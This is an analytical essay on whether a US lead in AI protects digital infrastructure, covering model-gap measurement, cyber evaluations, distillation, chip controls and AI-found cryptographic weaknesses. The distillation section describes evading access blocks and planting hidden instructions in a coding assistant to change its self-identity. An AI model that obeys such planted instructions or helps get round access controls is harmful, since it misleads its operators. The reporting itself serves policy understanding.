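# AI leadership as a national security goal, and what it protects

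## The claim that AI leadership makes a country secure

On 2 December 2026, three US government agencies issued a joint statement about AI and the security of computer systems. They were the Office of the National Cyber Director (ONCD), which advises the president on cyber policy; the National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks foreign codes and guards the government's own secrets; and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps the owners of power grids, hospitals and similar systems defend them. In the text on the NSA's website, the agencies wrote that American leadership in new technologies, including AI, brings prosperity and "also is essential to the security of our digital infrastructure".

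Findings that American AI companies had privately reported to the government prompted the statement. The findings, tied to the companies' newest models, weaken some of the cryptography now in use. Matishak and Martin (2026) reported in *Feds* that the agencies saw no "immediate and widespread threat", but that on the same day the NSA told operators of classified and military networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to newer methods. Amazon, Apple, Google, Microsoft, Anthropic, OpenAI and two other companies backed the effort, according to Paoletto in *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat*. The security researcher Soghoian (2026) pointed out in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* that two days later the public still did not know which cryptographic methods the findings affect.

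Officials can understandably draw a lesson about leadership from this, because American models found the weaknesses, American companies reported them, and American owners now have a chance to replace the weak parts before anyone else attacks them. But further down in the same statement, the agencies called it "inevitable" that these capabilities will spread, including to cybercriminals and adversaries. If so, a lead can give defenders time, but it cannot keep the capability from others for good. Whether that time is long enough and used well depends on many things besides who has the best model.

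### How leadership became a security goal

The goal is older than the current technology. In February 2019, during his first term, Donald Trump signed an order called *Maintaining American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence*, citing economic and national security. His successor, Joe Biden, issued the first full strategy on 24 October 2024, when he signed the White House's nearly 40-page *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2024). His own order on safe AI had required the memorandum a year earlier. *The Biden Administration's National Security Memorandum on AI Explained*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes it as by far the most comprehensive document of its kind up to then. Biden wanted the United States to lead in developing safe and trustworthy AI, to use AI in defence and intelligence, and to help shape international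 rules. He warned that a government that did not adopt AI with "responsible speed" risked "losing ground to strategic competitors", as quoted in *White House Releases Memorandum on Advancing U.S. Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), from the law firm Barnes & Thornburg.

Within days of returning to office in January 2025, Trump signed an order on *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025). The barriers were mostly Biden's rules. Vice President JD Vance took the same position on 11 February at an international AI summit in Paris, where he said the United States is "the leader in AI" and "plans to keep it that way" (Bloomberg Government, *Vance Warns Europe Against Over-Regulation of Emerging AI*, 2025). The full transcript, which The Spectator published under the title *Read*, also includes his best-known line, that the AI future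 would not be "won by hand-wringing about safety". Adamson and Madhani (2025), writing for the Associated Press, described the speech as a rebuke to European regulators and a sign of a widening three-way rift over the technology. Vance addressed security mainly in terms of theft, promising to keep American AI and chips from hostile governments.

In July 2025 the White House published *Winning the Race: America's AI Action Plan*, a programme for achieving AI leadership. Its three parts deal with speeding up innovation, building data centres and supplying their power, and spreading American technology among allies while denying it to rivals. In the opening pages Trump called "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance" a national security imperative.

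A country leads in AI if its best AI is ahead of everyone else's by any margin, while AI dominance, in the strict sense, is a lead so large that no rival can match or threaten it. Officials have rarely distinguished the two. In *Launching the Genesis Mission* (Federal Register, 2025), the order announcing a programme for AI in science, Trump wrote of "a race for global technology dominance". The legal scholars Frazier and Rozenshtein (2026) use "dominance" more loosely in *Dominating AI Requires Understanding AI*, to mean building and deploying the most capable models faster and more widely than adversaries do.

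Protecting computer systems became central to this policy rather late. Frazier and Rozenshtein write that until the spring of 2026 the Trump administration mostly treated government testing of AI models as something that slowed the country in the AI race. They saw a change in May, which they attribute partly to officials taking the cybersecurity risks of the newest models seriously. In the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, an order signed on 2 June, Trump wrote that advanced AI makes the nation stronger but also brings new national security considerations. A White House *Fact Sheet* (2026) on the order lists stronger cybersecurity, protected infrastructure and continued global leadership together as its aims. So by the summer the administration was treating AI as both a source of danger and part of the remedy, and the sentence of 2 December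 follows on from that.

On 29 September 2026 Trump ordered federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence", or SI, in place of "artificial intelligence". He had tried the name out at the United Nations a week before, and then in a poll of his social media followers, as Stanciuc (2026) recounted in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'*. *Executive Order Rebrands AI as "Super Intelligence"* (Wiley Rein, 2026) notes that SI takes over the existing legal definition of AI: a machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives that people have set. Superintelligence ordinarily means a hypothetical intellect beyond human abilities, as Giella (2026) explained in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*. The three agencies' December statement uses "SI" throughout to mean AI.

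In July 2017, China's State Council published a plan to make the country the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030, presenting AI as both a source of economic growth and a matter of national security. More recently, the government has put more emphasis on self-reliance. In April 2025, Xi Jinping told the Communist Party's Politburo that China must build up AI hardware and software under its own control. American limits on chip exports had increased the worry about depending on foreign technology.

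European leaders talk about sovereignty more than dominance. At the Paris summit where Vance spoke, Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, said global leadership was "still up for grabs" and announced a plan to raise €200 billion for AI, including €20 billion for very large computing centres. The European security argument is mainly about dependence. Europe rents AI models and computing from American firms and could lose access to them in a dispute, so in this view even an ally's lead in AI is a risk.

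### Three claims under one word

Trump opened a December 2025 White House order by writing that AI leadership will promote "national and economic security and dominance across many domains". That phrase contains at least three separate claims: that leadership makes a country richer, that it gives the country military power, and that it protects the country's own digital systems. Under the third claim, the country's telephone networks, banks, hospitals and power stations are safer than they would be if it trailed in AI.

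Evidence for one of these is not evidence for the others. Growth figures don't measure whether a hospital has installed its software updates. Military power can even conflict with security at home. Suppose a country's spies use AI to find a flaw that lets them into every telephone network abroad. This gives the country a military advantage but doesn't make its own networks safer. If those networks run the same equipment, they stay exposed for as long as the spies keep the flaw secret.

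The claim about digital systems should be tested first. The three agencies made this claim in December, and its steps can be checked against actual cases, which is hard to do for claims about a war that has not happened.

### The terms needed to test it

A *frontier model* is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, whether released or still inside a company. A general-purpose model can threaten cryptography even if nobody built it to break codes. The three agencies traced the new risk to cryptography back to the models' success with unsolved problems in mathematics. The frontier keeps moving, so a model that only one company has this year may have many equals next year.

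A *software vulnerability* is a mistake in a program that lets an outsider make the program do something its makers never intended. Soghoian gives the example of Heartbleed, a mistake in OpenSSL, then the most popular encryption software, that was made public in April 2014. It let attackers read pieces of a server's memory, including passwords and secret keys. Security engineers call a flaw a *zero-day* while the people who could repair it do not know about it, because those people have had zero days to work on it. The repair, called a patch, is usually a small change to the program, and it helps only those who install it.

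*Public-key cryptography* lets two computers that have never been in contact agree on a secret while strangers listen to everything they send. Each computer publishes one key and keeps a matching key private. Anyone can lock a message with the public key, but only the private key opens it. A related method produces digital signatures, which a phone uses to check that an update comes from the manufacturer.

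The two keys are mathematically related, so the scheme is secure only if it is very hard to work out the private key from the public one. In RSA, a widely used scheme from the 1970s, the hard problem is factoring. Multiplying 53 by 61 to get 3,233 is quick, but finding those two prime numbers from 3,233 takes longer. When the product has about 600 digits, no published method can find the primes in a useful time on an ordinary computer. Elliptic-curve cryptography, also widely used on the web, relies on a different problem that is likewise easy in one direction and hard in the other.

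Nobody has proved that either problem is hard. Cryptographers believe both are because many clever people have tried for decades to solve them and failed. That is decent evidence, but it covers only the people and machines that have tried so far, so cryptographers worry about a machine that is unusually good at mathematics.

*Post-quantum cryptography* is the planned replacement. Quantum computers work on different physical principles from ordinary ones, and a large enough one could factor big numbers quickly, though none that large exists yet. The NSA's *Post-Quantum Cryptography* defines the new methods as a family of algorithms designed to withstand such machines. They run on ordinary computers and use different mathematics. Switching early matters because an adversary can record encrypted traffic today and read it years later, once the means exist, a practice called *harvest now, decrypt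 later*. Matishak and Martin reported that, according to the NSA, adversaries are already doing this.

Engineers can fix a flaw in one program with a patch. A weakness in the mathematics of an encryption method affects every program that uses the method, even those written without mistakes, and engineers have to replace the method in browsers, bank cards, cars and satellites. Neither repair protects messages that someone has already recorded.

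*Critical infrastructure* means the systems whose failure would endanger a country, such as power, water, telephone networks, hospitals and payments. In the United States, private companies and local authorities run much of it, so the federal government mostly cannot make repairs itself. It can advise the operators and sometimes compel them to act. Frazier and Rozenshtein mention that CISA has urged operators to plan for running offline during a cyberattack, which suggests that the agency does not expect every repair to come in time.

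### Four conditions for a lead to protect anything

How, then, would having the best AI make a water company safer? The agencies did not publish a breakdown of the steps. The following one is this text's own analysis. A lead protects a system if:

1. the leader finds the weakness first;
2. adversaries do not obtain or rediscover it in the meantime;
3. the owners of the system repair it in time;
4. those who hold the finding use it for defence.

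A hypothetical case shows what each condition does. Country A is eight months ahead of country B in AI. In January a frontier model in A finds a flaw in the remote-control software of a water pump used by 400 waterworks in A. The AI company tells the manufacturer, which has a patch ready in March, and by July all 400 waterworks have installed it. In September B's models become good enough to find the flaw, and B's hackers find it, but A has no unpatched pumps left to attack. In this case, A's lead has worked as the three agencies say it does.

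If the first condition doesn't hold, A can have the better model overall and B can still find a particular flaw first. Nobody in A uses the model to check pump software, because there are ten thousand other programs to check and the pump maker cannot pay for the search. B's hackers care about little besides waterworks, so they run a weaker model on the pump software for months and find the flaw before A does.

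The second condition can fail even if A finds the flaw in January as before. B's spies might copy the company's report in February. Even if they don't, anyone can compare the old and new versions of the software when the patch comes out in March and see what the manufacturer changed, which is a strong hint about where the flaw was. B can then attack every waterworks that has not yet installed the patch, so the eight months shrink to two.

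Or suppose that A keeps the secret well, but 60 of the waterworks cannot stop their pumps for an update until the following spring. In September B finds the flaw on schedule and uses it to break into those 60. Sixty towns lose clean water despite A's lead and the patch.

In the last variant, A's intelligence service hears of the flaw in January and notices that B's waterworks use the same pump. It asks the company not to tell the manufacturer, so that the service can use the flaw against B if there is ever a conflict. The manufacturer therefore issues no patch, and when B's hackers find the flaw in September, all 400 of A's waterworks are open to them.

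Let *R* be the time from the discovery of a flaw to the last repair, and *W* the time from the discovery until an adversary has the flaw too. The system is safe if *R* < *W*. In the simplest version of the story, *W* was equal to the AI lead of eight months. *W* was also eight months for the 60 slow waterworks and for the flaw that the intelligence service kept secret, but protection failed in those cases because the repair came too late or not at all. *W* fell to a month or two when B's spies copied the report or its hackers studied the patch, and it was negative when B found the flaw first. *W* equals the AI lead only if B's hackers must wait for a model as good as A's, and theft, luck or a patient search can each make that wait unnecessary. *R* depends mostly on maintenance schedules, budgets and staff at the waterworks, though AI can shorten it somewhat by writing the patch faster.

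The conditions also conflict. Telling 400 waterworks about a flaw is the surest way to get it repaired, but it also makes it likely that word will get out. An owner who wants a quick repair and an official who wants secrecy can both be acting for defence and still disagree about what to do next.

The four conditions concern whether a lead in AI is enough to protect a country, but the agencies also called a lead "essential", meaning that the country cannot do without one. Heartbleed casts doubt on that claim. An engineer at Google and a small Finnish company, Codenomicon, found the flaw independently within days of each other, after it had gone unnoticed for two years. The patch then protected servers wherever administrators installed it, including in countries that had no part in finding the flaw. A country that trails in AI can be just as well protected as the leader if the leader reports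 what it finds to manufacturers who sell everywhere. A country that leads does not have to rely on another's willingness to report. That is a useful advantage, particularly if China is the likely alternative leader, but a smaller one than "essential" suggests.

An order that Trump signed in June 2026 sets deadlines for repairing cryptography. As Matishak and Martin summarise it, the most important systems must use post-quantum methods for exchanging keys by 2030 and for signatures by 2031, and federal agencies have until 2035 to finish. Soghoian reports that NIST, which sets civilian standards, has since said it will publish a more aggressive timetable. Even a much faster schedule would probably take years, while leads in AI are usually counted in months.

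## What it means to lead in AI, and how large the lead is

When people give the AI lead in months, they are normally comparing the best released American model with the best released Chinese one. But a country can also lead in unreleased models, in computing capacity, in how widely its businesses and agencies use AI, or in the open-weight models that other people build on. At the end of 2026, the United States leads in some of these and China in others.

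### Five things to lead in

Two American companies, OpenAI and Anthropic, lead in released models. In late November 2026, *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) compared the newest models on 206 hard tasks from fields such as chip design, law and cybersecurity. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 19.3% and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 16.4%. The best model from any other company, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, scored 10.9%, so the new releases from the Chinese companies Alibaba and Moonshot scored lower.

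The best unreleased model is probably American too, because training one takes an enormous number of chips. The writer Dan Wang, in Freedom Frequency's *America and China* (November 2026), estimated that the United States has roughly seven times China's computing capacity and that its laboratories are six to nine months ahead. He thinks the gap in computing is still widening. But China is far ahead in electricity, which is almost as important to data centres as chips. It has added nearly 2,000 gigawatts of generating capacity since 2020, compared with about 200 in the United States, and is building 39 nuclear power plants while the United States is building none.

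Adoption is harder to measure. China's government has a programme called AI Plus to bring AI into factories, hospitals, schools and public offices, as the researcher Kyle Chan told a committee of Congress in April 2026. China installs industrial robots at nine times the American rate, according to The Next Web's *Stanford’s AI Index finds China has nearly closed the performance gap* (2026), although private investors put 23 times as much money into AI in the United States as in China. Wang mentions a survey in which 84% of Chinese respondents were optimistic about AI, more than double the American share. A Chinese lead in adoption is plausible, but these figures don't prove it, because industrial robots may contain no AI and people who are optimistic about AI may not use it.

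China is clearly ahead in open-weight models. Counterpoint Research (2026) found in July that no Western open model was as capable as Moonshot's Kimi K3 or GLM-5.2, from the Beijing company Z.ai. NIST (2025) found that downloads of models from DeepSeek, another Chinese company, rose nearly 1,000% between January and September 2025. Brookings, a Washington think tank, reported that the cheaper Chinese models are winning customers even in the United States. The market for open models is now large. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) noted in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that a single company, Fireworks, processes twice as much text a day as OpenAI's service for developers did in March. Williams (2026) warned in *China’s Open-Weight Challenge to U.S. AI Leadership* that America, which has bet on frontier models, could be losing ground to China's cheaper open-weight models.

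### From test scores to months

CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, belongs to NIST. In April 2026 it tested DeepSeek's newest model, V4 Pro, and CAISI (2026) concluded that the model was about eight months behind the American frontier. The method comes from the theory of school exams. If many students answer many questions, a statistician can work out from the pattern of right and wrong answers how able each student is and how hard each question is, on one common scale. CAISI treats AI models as the students. A model with ability θ solves a task of difficulty δ with probability

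*p* = 1 / (1 + e^(δ − θ)),

which is one half when the two are equal and approaches 1 as the model gets better. CAISI then stretches the scale so that every 200 points triple the odds of solving a task. DeepSeek V4 came out at 800 points and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at 1,260. A difference of 460 points multiplies the odds by about 12.5, so where DeepSeek V4 has an even chance at a task, GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93% of the time.

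The last step is to convert the gap in points into time. DeepSeek V4 was about as able as GPT-5, which OpenAI had released some eight months before. In DeepSeek's own tests, V4 appeared level with American models that were only two months old. CAISI had fixed its list of tests in advance and included some that no company could have practised on. One of these, PortBench, requires a model to rewrite a program in another programming language. DeepSeek V4 scored 44% on it and GPT-5.5 scored 78%. On one of the public mathematics contests, they scored 97% and 100%.

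That contrast explains why newspapers can report a tiny gap in the same year. The Next Web reported a Stanford figure of 2.7%, and in October the state-owned China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) gave about 3%. A percentage gap depends heavily on how hard the tests are. Two models that can do nearly everything in a test will score within a few points of each other, even if one is much better at harder work.

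The research organisation Epoch AI combines many tests in a similar way. It found that every model at the frontier since 2023 had come from the United States, and that Chinese models had trailed by an average of seven months, with gaps ranging from four to fourteen months. Its data run to December 2025.

### Kimi K3

Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and released its weights on 27 July. Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that ranks models, placed K3 third in the world at launch, with a score of 57 on its index. Only Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol did better, and both had been out for less than six weeks. Fortune (2026) reported that analysts had not expected a Chinese model of this strength until early 2027. The news site Axios headlined its story *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). According to the Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi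 K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S*, Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, wrote that China had caught up.

K3 was the best in the world at some things. The Decoder's *Moonshot's Kimi K3 outperforms Fable 5 in frontend code* reports that people who compared web pages built by different models preferred K3's. But K3 solved only about 39% of the problems in the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a research-level mathematics benchmark, far fewer than the best American models did.

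*Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, by the pseudonymous analyst scaling01 (2026), measures K3's distance from the frontier in several ways. Two of the methods estimate how long ago an American model was as good as K3 is now, using either the nearest American models or trend lines drawn through many models.

| Index | Gap from the nearest American models | Gap from trend lines |
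|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis | 1.2 to 1.6 months | 2.9 months |
| Epoch (preliminary score) | 4.4 to 5.3 months | 6.1 months |

More than half of the Artificial Analysis index is short coding problems and office-type tasks, at which K3 is strong. Epoch's index accounts for each test's difficulty, so scaling01 trusts it more as a measure of general ability. That seems right, although Epoch's score for K3 rested on only the first few results.

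The lead can also be measured by forecasting how long the country behind will need to match the leader's best model. On current trends, scaling01 estimated, a Chinese model would match Claude Mythos Preview in March 2027. That is eleven months after Anthropic gave the model to a limited group of organisations in April 2026, with a likely range of about nine to fourteen months. This figure is the more relevant one for defence because it comes closest to *W*, the head start a defender gets when an adversary must wait for an equally good model. It is also less certain, because it is a forecast and analysts had just been wrong about K3.

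Other estimates made after K3's release are close to these. In *On Kimi K3*, Zvi Mowshowitz put the model at least four months behind and guessed six. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition* (2026), Chris McGuire put China six to eight months behind. By late November, Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, expected the gap to reach as much as nine months. Four to nine months is therefore a fair summary for released models, and the eight months in the waterworks example is near the high end of that range. Since 2023 the lead has only gone up and down, though some supporters of dominance expect a lead to become permanent at some point.

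### Finding flaws is a separate ability

A model's general ability is an average over many skills, and its hacking skill may be well above or below that average. CAISI and its British counterpart, the AI Security Institute, tested K3 on hacking in July. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes a test on 41 real flaws from the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs the programs in web pages. For each flaw, the model had to build an exploit, a piece of code that turns the flaw into a working attack. The most serious kind of attack lets the intruder run any program on the victim's machine. The best American models achieved this on 20 of the 41 flaws on average, and K3 never did.

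The institutes also had K3 attack a simulated company network of about 20 machines, a job that takes a human expert roughly 20 hours. On average, K3 completed 17 of the 32 steps, and the best American models completed 28.5. K3 finished the whole attack in one of its ten attempts. The network had no defenders, but the testers concluded that K3 could break into small, poorly protected organisations by itself once someone had given it a way in.

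K3 was close to the frontier in general ability but much further behind in hacking, whereas GLM-5.2 was closer in hacking. According to CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), GLM-5.2 matched an American model from December 2025 in general ability and one from February 2026 in hacking. Z.ai released it in June 2026, so it was about six months behind overall but only four months behind in hacking, the skill that defenders worry about. A single number for the AI lead would have misled a defender about either model.

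In the browser test, CAISI gives each model the flawed program together with the patch that repairs it. The test therefore measures how well a model can attack systems whose owners have not yet installed the patch, which was the danger after March in the waterworks example. It doesn't measure how well a model finds flaws that nobody knows about (zero-days). A model could be poor at building exploits and still good at spotting mistakes, so even if K3 trails badly on this test, it may be closer to the frontier in finding zero-days. But 41 tasks in one browser are too few to support much confidence either way.

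### What nobody outside can measure

Anthropic's staff had access to Mythos Preview on 24 February 2026, according to company documentation cited by scaling01. A limited release followed on 7 April, and the public got Fable 5, a model of about the same ability, on 9 June. If the February version was as good as the later one, judging Anthropic by its public products would date this ability three and a half months too late. scaling01 believed that by July American companies were holding back even stronger models because the law on releasing them was uncertain after Washington briefly imposed export controls on Fable and Mythos.

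The same uncertainty applies to China. A civilian or military laboratory there could have a model that nobody abroad has tested. So far Chinese companies have published their best work quickly, which makes this less likely, but that may change. FDD (2026), a Washington think tank, described reports that China's Commerce Ministry had discussed export controls on Chinese models, including open ones. If the ministry imposes them, outsiders will have fewer models to test and will find it harder to judge how far China has come.

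Even released models can perform worse in their public versions than in official tests. CAISI tested American models with some of their safeguards switched off, because filters block many hacking requests in normal use. Kan and colleagues found that such filters lower the cybersecurity scores of Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra. An American waterworks with an ordinary subscription may therefore get much less help than the official comparison suggests. K3's safeguards, by contrast, did not stop it from attempting the attacks.

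### How a lead leaks away

Even an accurate estimate of the gap holds only while rivals have to develop the capabilities themselves, and they have several ways to avoid doing so.

Published research is the oldest way for rivals to learn a leader's methods. Eight researchers working at Google described the transformer, the design behind nearly all of today's language models, in a public paper in 2017, and anyone could use it. Even without a paper, a product can show rivals that an approach works, so they can skip others that don't. In the third quarter of 2024, American companies introduced models that reason at length before answering, and DeepSeek released its own, R1, the following January.

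A company that releases open weights gives away the finished model. Epoch AI found that the best open models of 2026 have been only four months behind the best closed ones on average. Defenders have to plan for that gap as well, because the people who download open models include criminals and small states that could never train such a model. McGuire explained to the Council on Foreign Relations that K3 is too big for a laptop and needs specialised chips, most of them American. But an attacker could rent those chips by the hour.

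Researchers who change jobs take their knowledge with them, including what they learned from failures. The United States has long gained from this. Wang writes that many Chinese researchers work in American laboratories, drawn by the pay and access to chips. But the flow of AI talent into the United States has fallen by 89%, according to The Next Web. That decline reduces the number of people who might take American methods home, but it also leaves fewer researchers to build the next American model.

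Theft of the weights would be the most complete leak. The weights are a file of numbers, and whoever has the file has the model. K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, which at one byte each take up 2.8 terabytes and fit on an ordinary hard drive. A thief gets what the laboratory spent years and billions of dollars on and can remove the safeguards, though he still needs chips to run the model. In terms of the four conditions, *W* could shrink from months to days. In March 2023, somebody posted the weights of Meta's first Llama model online about a week after the company began sharing them with approved researchers. Llama was no danger to anyone's infrastructure, but the episode shows how quickly a leak can happen. A laboratory can make theft harder by giving few people access to the weights and by limiting how fast data can leave its servers, so that copying terabytes takes a long time.

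### Copying a model through its answers

A company can distill a rival's model without a break-in. It sends the model huge numbers of questions, collects the answers, and trains its own model on them. American laboratories routinely distill their own models to make smaller and cheaper versions, but their terms of use forbid customers to distill them.

In September 2026 the NSA, CISA and FBI warned in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026) that DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai had extracted billions of tokens (pieces of words) from American companies' models since at least late 2024. The agencies said the firms did this through millions of exchanges, probably with the Chinese government's awareness. They called distillation the core of the firms' development strategy.

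They also described how it works. American companies block users in China, so the firms go through resellers known as "transfer stations", which hide where a request comes from. They buy subscriptions in bulk and share them among developers. If one route closes, their software switches to another. Some requests are designed to draw out a model's step-by-step reasoning, which is more useful for training than the answer alone. MiniMax fed Anthropic's coding tool hidden instructions meant to convince it that it was a MiniMax product.

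The agencies' timeline for DeepSeek is inconsistent. They write that the company copied several American models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train its V3 and R1. But two of the models they list, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, came out in August and September 2025, after R1 and after the period the agencies give. Perhaps the agencies combined several campaigns, or meant later versions of DeepSeek's models. Either way, the list is poor evidence of how much R1 depended on copying.

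The agencies say Moonshot trained Kimi K3 on a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5. That fits other signs, such as K3's tendency to identify itself as Claude, which McGuire mentions. But Moonshot announced K3 only 37 days after Fable 5 came out. Unless it had earlier access, it could have used Fable 5's answers only in the last part of training, when a company refines an existing model. Mowshowitz likewise judged K3 to be closer to the frontier in this late stage than in the long first stage. So distillation probably explains some of K3's rise, though as scaling01 points out, no outsider knows how much.

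Copying from American models may also explain why K3 was weak at hacking, as The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests. The public versions of those models refuse much of this work, so there were presumably few good answers to copy. If so, these safeguards also make hacking skill harder to copy, though they weren't built for that. A Chinese company could still train the skill by other means, as the results for GLM-5.2 suggest.

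### Can chip controls and better security hold the gap open?

Since October 2022 the United States has restricted the sale of advanced AI chips to China. David Feith told a Senate committee in 2026 that these controls are important for preserving America's national security advantages. There is decent evidence that they achieve their immediate aim. Chan testified that Chinese laboratories are short of computing power, partly because of the controls, and Wang expects Chinese chips to need at least another decade to come close to the leading American ones. McGuire cites K3, which the White House said Moonshot had trained on banned American chips located in Thailand, and concludes that China is becoming more reliant on American technology. He adds that a rival can't copy all of a model's training through distillation, so cutting off chips would make the rest of the training as hard as possible.

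The Thai chips are also evidence against the controls, since Moonshot got to use them. Earlier, Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, had legally sold China two chips adapted to stay just under the first limits. Washington took a year to close that gap, and Nvidia's sales to China in that year exceeded $9 billion, Gregory Allen told Congress. Another objection is that the controls push China to build its own industry. The Cipher Brief accepts that they gained time but argues that they also created a separate Chinese ecosystem beyond Western influence. According to Eye on China's *Where Are They Now*, the share of its AI chips that China supplied for itself rose from under 10% in 2020 to 41% in 2025. By April 2026 Beijing was itself blocking purchases of the H200, a chip that Washington had agreed to let Nvidia sell. Part of the shortage is therefore China's own choice, which suggests that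 its leaders would accept a year or two of slower progress to become independent.

When K3 appeared, after nearly four years of controls, the gap in released models was about five months, somewhat below the average since 2023. The controls have not widened the gap. They may have kept it from closing, but nobody can know what would have happened without them. Seven times the computing capacity seems to have given the United States a lead of months rather than years.

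The lead in chips may matter more for security than the lead in months. A company needs chips both to train a model and to run it, so with seven times as many it can run far more copies at once. If somebody pays for the search, this mostly helps defenders, who have thousands of programs to check, while an attacker may need only one.

Better security at the laboratories can stop a thief from taking a model's weights, but it works less well against distillation, because the copier looks like a customer. The September advisory recommends that companies watch for suspicious accounts, share what they learn with each other, and subtly alter the answers they give to suspected copiers. A company that alters its answers will sometimes mistake an honest user for a copier and give that user worse ones. McGuire doubts that the United States can stop this copying completely. A laboratory could keep copiers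 from using its best model by refusing to sell it, as Anthropic did at first with Mythos Preview, but then most of the waterworks, hospitals and software makers that the lead is meant to protect could not use it either.

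## Encrypted systems: what finding a weakness first protects

Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced on 5 December that their researchers had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The researchers had been testing unreleased models, so for a while nobody else could search with the same tools. An AI lead is supposed to give this kind of head start. Its value to the owner of an encrypted system depends on how long rivals take to find the same weaknesses and how long the owner takes to replace the weak cryptography.

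### What an elliptic curve hides

According to press reports, the weaknesses concern elliptic-curve cryptography. An elliptic curve, in this use, is the set of whole-number solutions to an equation such as

*y*² = *x*³ + 2*x* + 2,

where only the remainder after division by a fixed prime number counts. If the prime is 17, the point (5, 1) is on the curve, because 5³ + 2·5 + 2 is 137, which leaves a remainder of 1, and 1² is also 1.

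Mathematicians have a rule for adding two points on the curve to get a third. Call the point (5, 1) *P*. Adding *P* to itself repeatedly gives 2*P* = (6, 3), 3*P* = (10, 6), 4*P* = (3, 1) and so on, and the sequence repeats after 19 steps. The points follow no visible order. Suppose you know *P* and *Q* = (0, 6), and that *Q* = *kP* for some number *k*. You can't read *k* off the coordinates, but on a curve this small you can try each multiple in turn and find that *k* is 7.

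Browsers and phones use curves with about 2^256 points, a number with 78 digits. Getting from *k* to *kP* is still easy, because a computer can keep doubling (*P*, 2*P*, 4*P*, 8*P*) and reach any multiple in about 500 additions. To recover *k* from *kP*, the best published methods that work on any well-chosen curve need about 2^128 steps, roughly the square root of the number of points. A billion computers, each doing a billion steps a second, would need about 11 trillion years.

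Two strangers can use this to agree on a secret. One's computer picks a secret number *a* and sends *aP*, and the other's picks *b* and sends *bP*. Each computer multiplies the point it receives by its own secret number, so both arrive at the same point, *abP*. An eavesdropper sees *P*, *aP* and *bP*, but needs *a* or *b* to compute *abP*.

The figure of 2^128 steps assumes the best published method. A mathematical shortcut would lower the exponent, and even a small drop greatly reduces the work. If a shortcut brought 2^128 down to 2^80 (an invented number), the same billion computers would finish in two weeks. A larger curve might survive the same discovery. P-384, a 384-bit curve, starts at 2^192 steps. A shortcut that removed the same share of the exponent would leave 2^120 steps, or some 42 billion years of work for those computers, but there is no guarantee that an unknown shortcut would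 scale that way.

The main post-quantum standards are based on lattices, which are regular grids of points in hundreds of dimensions. In one version of the underlying hard problem, an attacker must find several hundred unknown whole numbers from a long list of equations whose results each contain a small random error. Without the errors, a computer could quickly solve the equations by eliminating one unknown after another, but with them, each elimination makes the errors bigger until they hide the answer. A better way of getting from *kP* to *k* doesn't help with this problem, because it doesn't involve an elliptic curve.

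NIST has standardised two such methods, ML-KEM for agreeing on keys and ML-DSA for signatures. Both use *structured* lattices, in which the numbers follow a repeating pattern. The pattern makes keys shorter and the arithmetic faster, but an attacker might be able to exploit it. *Unstructured* lattices lack this pattern and are less efficient.

### From July to December 2026

On 28 July Anthropic published two results that Claude Mythos Preview produced. *Some thoughts about Anthropic's new cryptanalysis results* (Green, 2026) summarises them as an attack on a signature scheme called HAWK and an improved attack on a shortened version of AES. AES is the cipher that scrambles data once two computers have agreed on a key. It mixes the data in ten rounds. The model sped up an attack on a seven-round version by a factor of 200 to 800, but the full version is unaffected.

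A more serious case was HAWK, a candidate for a future post-quantum standard. Experts had examined it for two years. *AI and Crypto, Friends and Foes* (Birch, 2026) reports that the model worked largely alone for about 60 hours, used around $100,000 in computing, and found a hidden symmetry in the scheme's mathematics. For the smallest test version, this cut the work of recovering a secret key from about 2^64 operations to 2^38, a factor of 67 million. HAWK's designers confirmed the result and withdrew the scheme from NIST's process.

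This is about as well as finding a weakness first can turn out, because HAWK was still only a candidate and there were no installed systems to repair. But the discovery protected future users of a standard, wherever they lived, and they would have gained just as much if a Swiss university had found the symmetry.

In September, Pimpale (2026) warned in *AI Could End Encryption as We Know It* that mathematics done by AI might break the assumptions behind public-key encryption. That month, programmers using AI agents twice set a new record for factoring RSA numbers, first at 862 bits and then at 896. Birch stresses that they used a faster program for an existing algorithm, not new mathematics, and that real RSA keys have 2,048 bits. Writing on 22 October, he concluded that nothing in widespread use had been broken. But he found it odd that OpenAI's list of 376 new mathematical papers contained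 no cryptography, and he asked why anyone whose AI could break important codes would tell the world.

Rumours spread in the second half of November, including false claims that AI had broken RSA. On 30 November Anthropic published four papers on lattices. Martin (2026), in *AI ‘encryption-breaking’ discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say*, reported that three support the security of lattice-based encryption. The fourth describes a new quantum attack on the kind of structured lattice that ML-KEM and ML-DSA use.

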